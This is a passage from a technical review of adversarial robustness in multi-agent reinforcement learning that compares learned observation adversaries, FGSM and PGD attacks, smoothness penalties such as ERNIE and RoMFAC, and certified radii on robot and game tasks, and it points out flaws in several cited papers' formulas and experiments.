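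Ahmed tested a standard team under 21 disturbances, 11 using random noise and 10 using gradient attacks. On average, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals with clean observations, 73.3% across all 21 disturbances, and only 2.5% in the worst case. The 73.3% figure averages over both kinds of disturbance, so it is a poor measure of the effect of either. The 2.5% figure is also hard to interpret, because Ahmed attributes it to a one-step gradient attack with ε = 0.20, yet 72.5% of the robots reached their goals under a ten-step attack with the same budget, repeated from five starting points.

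Training can also use random noise without making the policy act on false readings. Ahmed adds uniform noise of up to 0.08 to an observation, compares the policy's action probabilities with and without it, and penalizes the difference. This requires one extra pass through the network per batch. Combined with gradient attacks during training, this penalty raised the worst-case result from 2.5% to 59.2% and left clean performance at 96.7%. It is unclear how much the uniform noise contributed, because no method in the comparison used it alone.

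### Two formats with a learned direction

He and colleagues tested two perturbation functions in their game, both of which combine the true state $s$ with adversary $i$'s vector $b^i$:

$$f_1(s, b^i) = s + b^i, \qquad f_2(s, b^i) = s + \text{Gaussian}(b^i, \Sigma).$$

The linear format is $f_1$. The Gaussian format, $f_2$, adds a random sample to the state, drawn from a Gaussian with mean $b^i$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that is fixed in advance.

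The linear and Gaussian formats both have a learned adversary, although their names can suggest a fixed rule and ordinary sensor noise. "Linear" means only that the function adds $b^i$ to $s$. The adversary is a neural network, so $b^i$ can depend on the state in complicated ways. For example, it can shift robot 2's reading to the left when robot 1 is heading for the left landmark and to the right otherwise. He and colleagues call $b^i$ "a random noise", which is also confusing, because a trained adversary with a deterministic policy outputs the same vector whenever it sees the same state.

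The Gaussian format reduces to the linear format as $\Sigma$ shrinks to zero, and to ordinary Gaussian noise if the adversary always outputs zero. Between these limits, it resembles a sensor with random error and a bias, where the bias is always as harmful as the adversary can make it.

### How the agents and adversaries learn

He and colleagues train both sides with an algorithm they call RMAAC, for robust multi-agent actor-critic. It works much like MADDPG, except that every agent has an adversary and the critic $q^i(s, a, b)$ also sees what all the adversaries did. One round of training goes as follows:

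1. Each adversary reads the true state and outputs $b^i = \rho^i(s)$, plus a little random exploration. The perturbation function turns this into the perceived state $\tilde{s}^i$.
2. Each agent acts on $\tilde{s}^i$, again with some exploration. The environment returns the rewards and the next state $s'$.
3. The algorithm stores the true state, the perceived states, both sides' actions, the rewards and the next state.
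4. For each agent, it draws 1,024 stored steps and trains the critic to predict $r^i + \gamma q^{i\prime}(s', a', b')$. Here $q^{i\prime}$ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, and $a'$ and $b'$ are the actions that similar copies of the agents and adversaries choose next.
5. It changes the agent's parameters $\theta^i$ to raise the critic's estimate and the adversary's parameters $\omega^i$ to lower it.

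For deterministic policies, the gradients in the last step are

$$\nabla_{\theta^i} J^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta^i}\pi^i(\tilde{s}^i)\;\nabla_{a^i} q^i\right],$$

$$\nabla_{\omega^i} J^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\omega^i}\rho^i(s)\left(\nabla_{b^i} q^i + \nabla_{b^i} f\;\nabla_{\tilde{s}^i}\pi^i(\tilde{s}^i)\;\nabla_{a^i} q^i\right)\right].$$

The first is the usual MADDPG update, computed at the perceived state. The long product in the second traces how a change in the adversary's parameters changes $b^i$, then what the agent perceives, then the agent's action, and finally the return. The adversary thus uses the agent's own network to find the most harmful false reading. Both formats add $b^i$ to the state, so $\nabla_{b^i} f$ is the identity matrix in both, and the same code can train either one.

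The remaining term, $\nabla_{b^i} q^i$, should be zero in these experiments if the critic is accurate and the agents have no memory. A false reading affects the particle environments only through the action it causes, and that action is already an input to the critic. Any nonzero gradient here is therefore estimation error, which can send the adversary in a useless direction.

Anyone who implements the method from the paper should correct two formulas. The printed pseudocode computes the next actions $a'$ and $b'$ from the current state, whereas the critic's target needs them from the next state. The paper also gives a version for adversaries that choose $b^i$ at random:

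$$\nabla_{\omega^i} J^i = \mathbb{E}\left[q^i\left(\nabla_{\omega^i}\log \rho^i(b^i \mid s) + \text{reg}\right)\right],$$

where "reg" is again a product that runs through the agent's policy. That product doesn't belong in this version. Once the computer has drawn $b^i$, the agent's perceived state is fixed, and $\omega^i$ matters only through the probability of drawing that $b^i$. The logarithm already accounts for this, so adding "reg" biases the gradient. The deterministic formulas above don't have this problem.

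### What a budget of 0.5 allows

He and colleagues used ε = 0.5 in both formats and set $\Sigma$ to the identity matrix $I$, so each coordinate of the Gaussian noise has a variance of 1. In the linear format no number in the observation moves by more than 0.5. In the Gaussian format the budget limits only the mean. With the mean at zero, a coordinate stays within 0.5 of its true value with probability

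$$P(|Z| \le 0.5) \approx 0.38,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. With the mean at its limit of 0.5, the probability is $P(-1 \le Z \le 0) \approx 0.34$. All 18 numbers of a cooperative navigation reading stay within the budget about three times in 100 million when the mean is zero, and even less often when the adversary pushes. Neither the formula nor the pseudocode clips the samples. The Gaussian format therefore breaks the rule in the paper's own definition of the game, which requires the perceived state to lie within ε of the true one.

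With landmarks one unit apart, a shift of 0.5 moves robot 1's apparent position at most halfway from the left landmark to the middle one. In the Gaussian format, robot 1 appears closer to the middle landmark than to the left one in 31% of readings even if the adversary does nothing, and in 50% if it applies the full shift toward the middle landmark.

Most of this disturbance is random in any one coordinate. The mean squared error is at most $0.5^2 + 1 = 1.25$, and the adversary's push contributes 0.25 of that, or a fifth. But the push adds up across coordinates, while the random part mostly cancels. For a robot that sums 18 equally weighted inputs, the adversary can shift the total by $18 \times 0.5 = 9$, while the random part typically shifts it by $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$. The adversary can therefore strongly influence the robot's actions even though a plot of any single input would look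 like plain noise.

The Gaussian format also violates the bijection assumption of the existence theorem for robust equilibria, since any $b^i$ can produce any perceived state. The linear format satisfies that assumption, but the theorem doesn't cover a continuous floor under either format, so the support for both is experimental.

### Results with trained noise, random noise and none

He and colleagues trained teams in five particle environments for 10,000 episodes of 25 steps each. Two of the environments, cooperative navigation and cooperative communication, have no opponents. In cooperative communication, each of two agents knows only the other's target. The other three environments include opponents. In physical deception, two agents must keep an opponent from learning which landmark is the target. In keep away, an opponent tries to push a single agent away from its landmark, and in predator-prey,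 slower predators chase faster prey.

The baselines were MADDPG and M3DDPG, a variant that prepares agents for other agents' harmful actions. Neither had trained with disturbed observations. When adversaries trained with RMAAC added the noise, the RMAAC teams had the highest mean reward in all five environments with the Gaussian format and in all but keep away with the linear format. They also beat MAPPO in two cooperative tasks.

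As in the 2022 tests, the robust teams were tested against the same adversaries they had trained with. Here those adversaries had also learned to exploit the RMAAC agents specifically, so they may not have exposed the worst weaknesses of MADDPG and M3DDPG. Training a new adversary against each finished team would have made the comparison fairer.

The experiment also has no MADDPG team trained with plain Gaussian noise, so it is unclear how much of the improvement with the Gaussian format comes from the learned push and how much from practising with noisy observations. Han and colleagues compared their own method with stronger baselines, trained either with random perturbations or against a well-trained adversary, and still reported mean rewards up to 58.46% higher. That percentage is difficult to interpret when rewards are negative, because adding a constant to every reward would change it.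 He and colleagues add 100 to every reward in their charts to make the values positive, so the differences between their bars are meaningful but the ratios are not.

Under untargeted random noise drawn from a standard Gaussian, RMAAC performed best in cooperative communication, keep away and predator-prey, and about level with the baselines in cooperative navigation. With clean observations, it had the best mean reward in only one of the five environments, predator-prey. But in a larger predator-prey game, with six predators and two prey, the team trained with the Gaussian format had the highest mean reward under trained noise, random noise and no noise.

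He et al. regard the drop in performance on clean observations as the usual tradeoff for robustness. It could also have the same cause as in the two-room example, where a robot used to false reports failed with truthful ones. If an adversary always shifts readings 0.5 to the right during training, an agent that learns to subtract 0.5 will be off by 0.5 when the readings are accurate.

Later work suggests that training for robustness doesn't always reduce clean performance. Ahmed reported no such loss in 2026. Zhou et al. reported in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (2025) that teams trained against another kind of learned adversary withstood diverse observation perturbations and still did very well without them.

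### Larger budgets and other kinds of noise

He and colleagues also varied the size of the noise in cooperative communication, cooperative navigation and predator-prey. For the linear format, they trained teams with ε set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. Rewards during training were about the same for ε up to 0.1 and lowest at 2. For the Gaussian format, they tried variances from 0.001 to 3. Rewards were about the same up to 0.5 and lowest at 3. The smallest noise didn't always give the highest reward. We can't tell from these results how much noise to train with, because each team faced noise of a different size. A team may score lower at ε = 2 because it learned less, or only because its adversary is stronger.

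A second set of tests kept the trained team fixed and changed the noise. A team trained at ε = 0.5 with the linear format beat both baselines at every budget from 0.01 to 2 in all three environments. A team trained with the Gaussian format at a variance of 1 did the same at every variance from 0.001 to 3. However, the adversaries had learned their attacks at ε = 0.5. An adversary trained with a budget of 2 might find attacks that are impossible with 0.5, so the results at ε = 2 probably understate the danger.

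At the smallest budget, ε = 0.01, the linear format changes each number in an observation by at most 0.01, so the rewards should be almost the same as with clean observations. Yet the RMAAC team beat the baselines in all three environments at that budget, but only in predator-prey with clean observations. Perhaps the methods perform so similarly in the two cooperative tasks that their ranking changes from one test to the next. If so, neither the win at ε = 0.01 nor the loss with clean observations in those tasks is good evidence of which method is better.

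The most informative test gave the team trained with the Gaussian format four kinds of noise it had not trained with:

- Gaussian noise whose mean came from an earlier, weaker version of the adversary.
- Uniform noise between −ε and ε.
- Gaussian noise with a fixed mean of zero and a variance of 1.
- Laplace noise whose mean came from the fully trained adversary.

Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise. With a scale of 1, a sample lands more than 3 units from the mean about 5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a standard Gaussian.

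The RMAAC team had the highest mean reward under all four noise conditions in cooperative communication and predator-prey. In cooperative navigation, it was best under the weaker adversary and under Laplace noise, but slightly behind a baseline under uniform and fixed Gaussian noise. In that task, its advantage appeared only when the noise came from an adversary in its own training run, and changing the shape of the noise made little difference. This suggests that the team had learned to handle its own adversaries rather than noisy readings in general.

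The gain from memory varied between environments. He and colleagues gave the agents the current reading and the three before it, and averaged the results over ten runs. The mean reward rose from −54.75 to −52.83 in cooperative communication, from −210.41 to −208.19 in cooperative navigation and from −21.18 to −20.69 in keep away. The relative gains were larger in physical deception (5.71 to 7.72) and predator-prey (6.12 to 7.10). Four readings let an agent average out some of the random scatter in the Gaussian format, but they help less against a shift that is the same in every reading.

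### Comparing the two formats

The paper shows mean rewards only in charts, but it lists how much rewards varied between test episodes. The lists for clean observations and standard Gaussian noise are useful for comparing the two RMAAC teams, because both faced the same conditions.

| Variance of test rewards | Clean, linear-trained | Clean, Gaussian-trained | Random noise, linear-trained | Random noise, Gaussian-trained |
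|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative communication | 0.383 | 0.376 | 0.592 | 0.547 |
| Cooperative navigation | 0.413 | 0.361 | 0.336 | 0.330 |
| Physical deception | 0.175 | 0.165 | 0.222 | 0.292 |
| Keep away | 0.137 | 0.134 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| Predator-prey | 5.139 | 1.450 | 4.629 | 2.752 |

With clean observations, the rewards of teams trained with the Gaussian format varied less than those of the other teams in all five environments, though the difference was large only in predator-prey. Under random noise, their rewards varied less in three environments, equally in one and more in physical deception. Some advantage was to be expected, because random noise with a variance of 1 is close to what the Gaussian-trained teams had trained with, while the other teams had trained with shifts of at most 0.5. Low variance also doesn't imply good performance, since a team that fails every time has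 steady rewards.

The paper's list for trained noise probably contains a copying error. It gives M3DDPG a variance of 0.161 in predator-prey with the linear format, but the method's variance in the same environment is 2.711 with the Gaussian format, 3.644 with random noise and 4.681 with clean observations. The value 0.161 also appears one row higher, as RMAAC's variance in keep away. If it was copied by mistake, RMAAC's 3.213 is probably the lowest variance in predator-prey with the linear format, which would give RMAAC the lowest variance in four of the five environments with that format instead of three.

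The Gaussian format could plausibly produce steadier policies because random scatter hides the exact distortion, which pushes the agent towards actions that work for a range of true states. A linear adversary with a deterministic policy applies one particular distortion at any moment in training, and the agent may learn to reverse it, as in the example of subtracting 0.5. But the experiments don't isolate this effect, because the Gaussian teams also trained with much larger disturbances and no linear team had a budget chosen to match them.

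The fault being modelled is a better guide to choosing a format than these results. The linear format suits a sensor with a guaranteed tolerance or an attacker with a strict limit, because it keeps every disturbance within the budget. The Gaussian format suits a sensor with random scatter and an unknown bias, provided that $\Sigma$ matches the scatter measured on the real sensor. Setting $\Sigma$ to the identity matrix is reasonable only if errors of a full unit are typical. If the sensor has both scatter and a hard limit, the designer can redraw any sample that falls outside the limit, which gives a truncated Gaussian and makes ε a true budget.

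## Gradient attacks and smoothness penalties

A learned adversary needs thousands of episodes to discover which false readings hurt a team. A gradient attack, the usual form of white-box attack, gets similar information directly from the agent's network. Training already computes how the network's output changes with each weight, and the same calculation shows how the output changes with each input. This calculation is quick enough to run inside every training update.

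### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from research on image classifiers, moves every input by the full budget at once. Let $a$ be the action the agent prefers when it sees the clean observation $o$. The loss $\ell = -\log \pi(a \mid o)$ rises as that action becomes less likely, so the attack follows its gradient:

$$\tilde{o} = o + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_o\, \ell).$$

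Suppose robot 2 chooses between left and right using three inputs, $o = (0.2, -0.4, 0.5)$. Its network computes the score $z = 2o_1 - o_2 + 0.5\,o_3$, and the robot goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. With the clean observation, $z = 1.05$ and the probability is 74%. The gradient of the loss is $(-0.52, 0.26, -0.13)$, so the attack lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second. With a budget of 0.4 per input, the robot receives $(-0.2, 0, 0.1)$. The score drops to −0.35 and the probability of going left to 41%, so the robot is now more likely to go right. The absolute values of the weights add up to 3.5, so any budget above 1.05/3.5 = 0.3 would have made right the more likely choice.

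When the score is linear, as here, no other shift within the $\ell_\infty$ budget lowers it further. Real networks are nonlinear, so a full step can overshoot. Suppose the score depends on a shift $\delta$ in one input as $z = 0.3 - 8\delta + 40\delta^2$. At $\delta = 0$ the score falls as $\delta$ grows, so FGSM with a budget of 0.2 jumps to $\delta = 0.2$, where the score is 0.3 again. A shift of 0.1 would have lowered it to −0.1.

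Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell)\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the allowed ball back to its edge. In the path-finding study by Ahmed, PGD takes ten steps of size $\alpha = 2\varepsilon/10$, which is 0.04 for a budget of 0.2. In the example, PGD starts from zero, reaches 0.08 after two steps, and then alternates between 0.08 and 0.12. The score is −0.084 at both points, so the robot changes its action.

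PGD often starts from a random point in the ball, and some objectives make this necessary. If the attack maximizes the difference between the action probabilities at $o$ and at $\tilde{o}$, that difference is at its minimum of zero at the clean observation, so the gradient there is also zero. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a little random noise to each gradient step.

### Aiming at a single action

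FGSM and PGD need the network's gradients, or those of a similar network, and a ball of allowed observations. The formula uses the sign of the gradient because the ball is $\ell_\infty$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best step for a linear score follows the gradient itself, so the inputs with the largest weights change most. A more serious limitation is that both attacks, in this form, aim only to change the agent's next action. Tests by Standen and colleagues showed that this may do the team little harm.

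QMIX has no separate actor, so the attacker targets one agent's action values. Suppose an agent values going left at 5.0 and going right at 4.8. To make it go right, the attack has to close the gap of 0.2, since lowering both values equally would not change the agent's choice. If the absolute derivatives of that gap with respect to the inputs add up to 4, a budget of just over 0.05 per input is enough, provided the network is nearly linear over that range.

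A critic lets the attacker look further ahead. The attack then searches for the perceived state whose resulting action has the lowest value in the true state:

$$\min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} Q\big(s, \pi(\tilde{s})\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues corrected an earlier version of this attack that also put the false state into the critic's first argument, even though the robot is still in the true state. Even a perfect critic assumes that the attack stops after the current step. Real critics are also unreliable, and PPO's critic estimates only $V(s)$, which can't compare actions. For their strongest tests, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a separate critic on the finished policy and penalized it for sharp changes in its estimates.

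A 2020 study compared attacks with different aims on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, using a perturbation budget of 0.05. An ordinary PPO policy scored 4,620 with clean observations. An attack that tried to change the next action as much as possible lowered the score only to 4,469, while an attack that used a separate critic lowered it to 914.

### Training on attacked observations

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that the obvious defence, training on attacked observations, was unreliable for single agents. On Humanoid, a simulated person with 376 inputs, a PPO policy attacked at half of its training steps scored 234 even when tested without an attack, compared with 5,271 for ordinary PPO. The choice of training attack may partly explain this. The attack looked for a false observation $\tilde{s}$ with a low $V(\tilde{s})$, which is the value of actually being in $\tilde{s}$. But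 the agent is still in the true state $s$, so the harm depends on the action that $\tilde{s}$ leads the policy to take there, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

Later results for teams are better, but the robustness they show is narrow. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that QMIX teams trained on FGSM observations often did well against FGSM in StarCraft, but the same teams' win rates dropped sharply under an attack that hid groups of teammates from each other and altered some of their actions.

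Training with small perturbations may not teach a team to manage without information about its teammates. Lee and colleagues propose a training method that blanks out the inputs containing this information. In one experiment, they replaced the blanking with FGSM or Gaussian noise on the same inputs, then tested the teams with one ally disabled. In a battle of eight marines a side, the win rate was 88.4% with blanking, 38.5% with FGSM and 78.1% with Gaussian noise. In a battle with mixed units, the rates were 88.7%, 77.6% and 71.9%, respectively.

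### Penalizing sharp changes in action

Instead of training the policy to earn reward on false observations, a designer can train it on clean ones and penalize it if its action probabilities change much within the ball. Zhang and colleagues justified this with a bound on the damage an optimal adversary $\nu^*$ can do:

$$\max_{s}\big[V_\pi(s) - V_{\pi,\nu^*}(s)\big] \;\le\; 2\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right) R_{\max}\; \max_{s}\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big).$$

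$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and the total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the share of probability that moves between actions. A policy that ignores its observations has a distance of zero and loses no reward when they are perturbed.

The bound is a weak guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it multiplies the distance by about 19,800, but the loss can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no false reading shifts more than about 0.5% of the probability. Even a shift that small can substantially reduce the return when mistakes are permanent. For example, a robot that earns 1 per step, but at each step has a 0.5% chance of falling down a staircase and earning nothing more, has an expected return of about 67 instead of 100.

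The state-adversarial version of PPO adds this penalty to the usual loss:

$$\kappa \sum_{s}\; \max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also measures the difference between two distributions and is easier to compute here. The weight $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Noisy gradient steps can approximate the inner maximum, or a convex relaxation can give an upper limit on the change across the whole ball. The relaxation can also certify that no allowed perturbation would change a given action. In a Q-learning version for Atari games, it certified every action in the Pong test episodes but only 47.5% of actions in RoadRunner.

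On Humanoid, the penalized policy scored 6,624 with clean observations and 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 5,271 and 884 for ordinary PPO. Those were the 2020 results. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, retrained such policies and added attacks with learned adversaries. Their results on Walker2d, with the original budget of 0.05, show how much the choice of attack matters:

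| Return on Walker2d | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in next action | Separate critic | Learned direction, then FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 336 |
| State-adversarial PPO | 4,875 | 4,907 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 997 |
| BARPO | 4,732 | 4,718 | 4,750 | 4,646 | 2,699 |

State-adversarial PPO appears almost unaffected by the attack that resembles its own penalty, but it loses four-fifths of its return under the last attack. That attack also ends with an FGSM step, so a single gradient step can do great damage if a network trained on long-run return chooses its direction.

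Li and colleagues propose BARPO, which combines ordinary training with training on observations that change the action probabilities as much as possible. Training directly against the adversary that minimizes return worked less well. On Walker2d it raised the worst result from 336 to 1,270 but cut the clean return to 2,095. Li and colleagues attribute this to mediocre but robust policies where the gradient vanishes and training stops. In a toy problem with two states, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at such a policy. Changing the next action can therefore be a good aim for training, even though it is a poor one for testing.

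### ERNIE and the attacker's response

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, brought the penalty to teams with a method called ERNIE. Each agent $k$ has its own term,

$$R(o_k; \theta_k) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(\pi_{\theta_k}(o_k + \delta),\, \pi_{\theta_k}(o_k)\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for random policies and an ordinary distance for deterministic ones. A few gradient steps approximate the maximum. The usual update then treats the resulting $\delta$ as a constant, although a different policy would have led to a different $\delta$. According to Bukharin and colleagues, this makes MARL training, which is already unstable, even less stable.

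Their remedy treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and knows how the follower will respond. The policy is the leader, and the perturbation after $K$ gradient steps, $\delta^K(\theta)$, is the follower's response. The gradient of the penalty gains a second term:

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial \delta^K}\,\frac{d\delta^K}{d\theta}.$$

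For example, take a policy with a single weight $\theta = 1$ and output $\theta o$, and let $D$ be the squared difference, $(\theta\delta)^2$. One gradient step of size 0.5 from $\delta = 0.1$ gives $\delta = 0.2$. With $\delta$ held constant at that value, the gradient of $D$ with respect to $\theta$ is $2\theta\delta^2 = 0.08$. But a larger weight would also have produced a larger attack step, and including that effect doubles the gradient to 0.16. The update as printed has no projection, so implementers must add one to enforce a strict bound on $\delta$.

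ERNIE doesn't add much computing time. In cooperative navigation with three agents, 50 episodes took 1.1 seconds with MADDPG, 1.8 with ERNIE and 3.3 with M3DDPG. The benefits depended on the underlying algorithm. Bukharin and colleagues trained four traffic lights on a 2×2 grid and then used copies of them to control larger networks. With QCOMBO, a method based on action values, ERNIE improved the reward on a 4×4 grid from −401.6 to −217.2. With COMA, an actor-critic method, ERNIE slightly lowered the reward, from −384.2 to −394.1, while the penalty without the Stackelberg term raised it to −369.4. Under observation noise, both forms of the penalty beat unpenalized COMA, with no clear difference between them.

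Unlike He and colleagues' tests of the Gaussian format, these experiments include a control team trained with a penalty on random Gaussian perturbations. That team did well under Gaussian noise but poorly when the cars' speed changed, while ERNIE did well under both. However, the traffic and drone tests disturbed observations only with Gaussian noise, so they don't show how ERNIE performs in the worst case its penalty is meant to prevent.

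ERNIE's theory also has a gap for teams. It includes a theorem that an environment with smooth rewards and transitions has a nearly optimal policy that is also smooth. The paper extends this to teams by treating the joint action as one large action, so the smooth policy in the proof assigns probabilities to joint actions. Agents acting independently may be unable to reproduce those probabilities. For example, suppose two robots stand side by side, halfway between two landmarks. A joint policy can always send them to different landmarks by choosing "left, right" half the time and "right, left" the other half. If each robot instead picks a landmark at random on its own, they pick the same one half the time.

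The effect of a small change also grows with team size. Suppose false readings give each agent an independent 1% chance of acting differently. The chance that at least one agent acts differently is then 3% in a team of three and 47% in a team of 64. A per-agent penalty strong enough for a team of three may therefore be too weak for a large team.

### RoMFAC for large teams

Mean-field methods make large teams manageable by letting each agent respond to the average action of its neighbours instead of to every neighbour separately. Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, added a penalty to one such method and published an extended version in 2023. Their "action loss" for agent $j$ is

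$$\max_{\tilde{s}^j}\; -\log \pi^j\big(z^j \mid \tilde{s}^j, \bar{a}^j\big),$$

where $z^j$ is the agent's most likely action in the clean state and $\bar{a}^j$ is its neighbours' average action. PGD finds the perturbed state.

This loss also pushes the agent to be certain, unlike a penalty on the change in probabilities. A policy that always tosses a coin has a state-adversarial penalty of zero, because false readings cannot affect it, but its action loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. In the two-player game from He and colleagues, the robust equilibrium without memory consists of coin tosses, so RoMFAC's loss would push the players away from it.

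Zhou and Liu first train the team without the penalty until its performance is stable. They then raise the penalty's weight from zero to its maximum three times, resetting it to zero before each new increase so that the agents can explore again. In a battle between two teams of 64, they attacked up to 64 agents with ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.075. The unprotected team won 66% of its games without an attack and none when all its agents were attacked. The team trained with their method, RoMFAC, won 100% and 90%. When they raised the penalty's weight only once, it won 52% and 26%.

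Three increases may also mean more training than one, which would make the comparison less fair. But extra training alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because a variant that raised the perturbation budget three times won only 24% of games with all agents under attack. In a pursuit task with 32 predators under attack, RoMFAC's reward was 3,714, compared with 1,089 for the unprotected team. The results table also lists 48 and 64 attacked agents for this task, but there are only 32 predators and the prey were not attacked, so those rows are probably repeats of the same condition. Both tasks used PGD in training and testing, so these 2022 results don't show how the teams would do against an adversary that aims to lower the return.

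### Four robots on a grid

In May 2026, Ahmed combined attacks and penalties in the path-finding task with four robots on an 8×8 grid. The robots share one network, so a weakness in it affects all of them. Training collects episodes with clean observations and then replaces 30% of the stored observations with versions perturbed by FGSM or PGD, using a budget of 0.15. The policy learns to repeat its successful actions despite the altered inputs. It gets no practice at recovering from a jam caused by a false reading, because the observations are altered only after the episodes are collected.

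These attacks take their gradients from an ordinary PPO policy that stays frozen. When they used the policy being trained, its entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, fell below 0.2 nats within a few iterations. That is roughly the entropy of a policy that chooses one action 95% of the time. Ahmed attributes the drop to the policy continually moving away from an attacker that kept following it, until the policy was almost deterministic and stopped exploring.

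Besides the uniform-noise penalty described earlier, the loss includes a penalty for the worst perturbation in the ball. Its weight is zero for the first 5% of training and rises to full strength over the next 15%, so that the robots can learn the task first. Every four iterations, the procedure tests the policy under FGSM and PGD at budgets of 0.10 and 0.20, and it keeps the version with the best average result. Selecting by success without attacks usually picked an earlier, more fragile version.

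A second recipe adds a term based on randomized smoothing. A smoothed policy makes many copies of an observation, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each and takes the action that the copies most often lead to. If that action has probability $p_A$, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the smoothed choice, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Ahmed penalizes the policy when this certified radius is below 0.20, in a further 50,000 steps of training. Success rates under the 21 attack settings were as follows:

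| | Clean success | Mean under attack | Worst setting | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| With the radius term in training | 95.0% ± 0.8 | 94.8% ± 0.3 | 77.5% ± 6.0 | 0.141 ± 0.016 |
| With the radius term added afterwards | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The last row shows a new policy that learned to imitate the adversarially trained one under noise, using episodes that the older policy had produced. It had the largest certified radius but failed at the task even without an attack. When it acted on its own, it reached situations that the older policy had never visited, so its training did not cover them. Adding the term during training avoids this because the policy learns from its own episodes.

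The radius term may not have caused the improvement from 59.2% to 77.5%. The mean certified radius barely changed, from 0.139 to 0.141. The extra training also attacked 40% of observations instead of 30% and gave a larger bonus for random actions, and no team was trained with those changes but without the radius term. The three runs behind the ± 6.0 all started from the same adversarially trained policy, so they don't capture differences in earlier training. Each setting has 30 episodes with four robots, so 2.5% is three robots out of 120, and the difference between 95.8% and 96.7% is one robot.

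The formula for the radius term also needs a correction. It counts how often four noisy copies of an observation lead to the same top action. This count stays constant under small changes to the weights and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Averaging the action probabilities of the copies would give a usable gradient.

### Is 2.5% the worst case?

FGSM is the one-step attack that produced the 2.5%, and PGD is the ten-step attack that left plain PPO at 72.5% with the same budget. PGD searches the same ball as FGSM and should find a perturbation at least as harmful, so the two numbers are hard to reconcile unless PGD optimizes its objective poorly or has the wrong objective.

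One possible explanation is that a robot under FGSM gets stuck. If a false reading makes it wait and nothing around it moves, it gets the same observation and the same perturbation at the next step, so it keeps waiting until time runs out. PGD starts from a new random point each time, so the robot's mistakes vary and may eventually free it. PGD could therefore change individual actions more often than FGSM and still do less harm over the whole episode. Recording how often each attack changes an action, and how often a robot repeats the same mistake, would test this explanation.

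The five starts also strengthen the attack less than they seem to, because the test ran all the episodes five times and reported the lowest of the five success rates. A stronger attack would try five starts for every observation and use the most harmful result. Even so, with a budget of 0.30, the best method's success rate in this test was 75.8%, below the headline result of 77.5% in its supposed worst setting.

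The improvement from robust training is also much smaller under this test. At a budget of 0.20, success rises from 72.5% for plain PPO to 79.2% with adversarial training and 82.5% with the radius term, a gain of 10 points instead of 75. At 0.30 the figures are 42.5%, 68.3% and 75.8%. The ranking stays the same, which is good evidence that the training helps. The results are little evidence of how the team would do against the most harmful perturbation within the budget, and Ahmed does not present them as a true worst case.

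### How much the certificate covers

A certificate doesn't depend on the strength of any attack, which would make it a good answer to these doubts if it covered a large enough budget. Ahmed uses $\sigma = 0.10$. If the top action has a probability of 0.9 under the noise, the radius is

$$R = 0.10 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 0.10 \times 1.28 = 0.128.$$

This is an $\ell_2$ distance. If an attacker spreads it evenly over the robot's 75 inputs, each input moves by

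$$\frac{0.128}{\sqrt{75}} \approx 0.015.$$

The FGSM attack moves each input by up to 0.20, more than thirteen times as far. More confident policies wouldn't close the gap, because the test estimates $p_A$ from only 500 noisy copies with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 500 agree, it can certify a probability of at most 0.986, which limits the radius to about 0.22, or 0.025 per input. The failed policy's mean radius of 0.207 was already close to that limit.

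The certificate also applies to single decisions of the smoothed policy, while the robots use the ordinary policy. Smoothing the robots' actions in operation would lower clean success to about 65%. Ahmed therefore treats the radius as a measure of the policy's smoothness, not as a safety guarantee.

On this grid, rounding each input to the nearest whole number would be a much simpler defence and would fully block the gradient attacks. Every clean input is either 0 or 1, so rounding always restores the original value if the attacker can move an input by at most 0.30, the largest budget in the five-start test. Plain PPO would then keep its clean success rate of 95.8%. The study excludes such preprocessing by design, and rounding wouldn't help with continuous inputs such as distances. It also wouldn't help with the most likely faults in a warehouse, where a sensor reports a wall that doesn't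 exist and an input changes from 0 to 1. A budget on the number of wrong cells would describe that threat better than a budget that allows a small shift in all 75 inputs.

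## Training a second network to perturb observations

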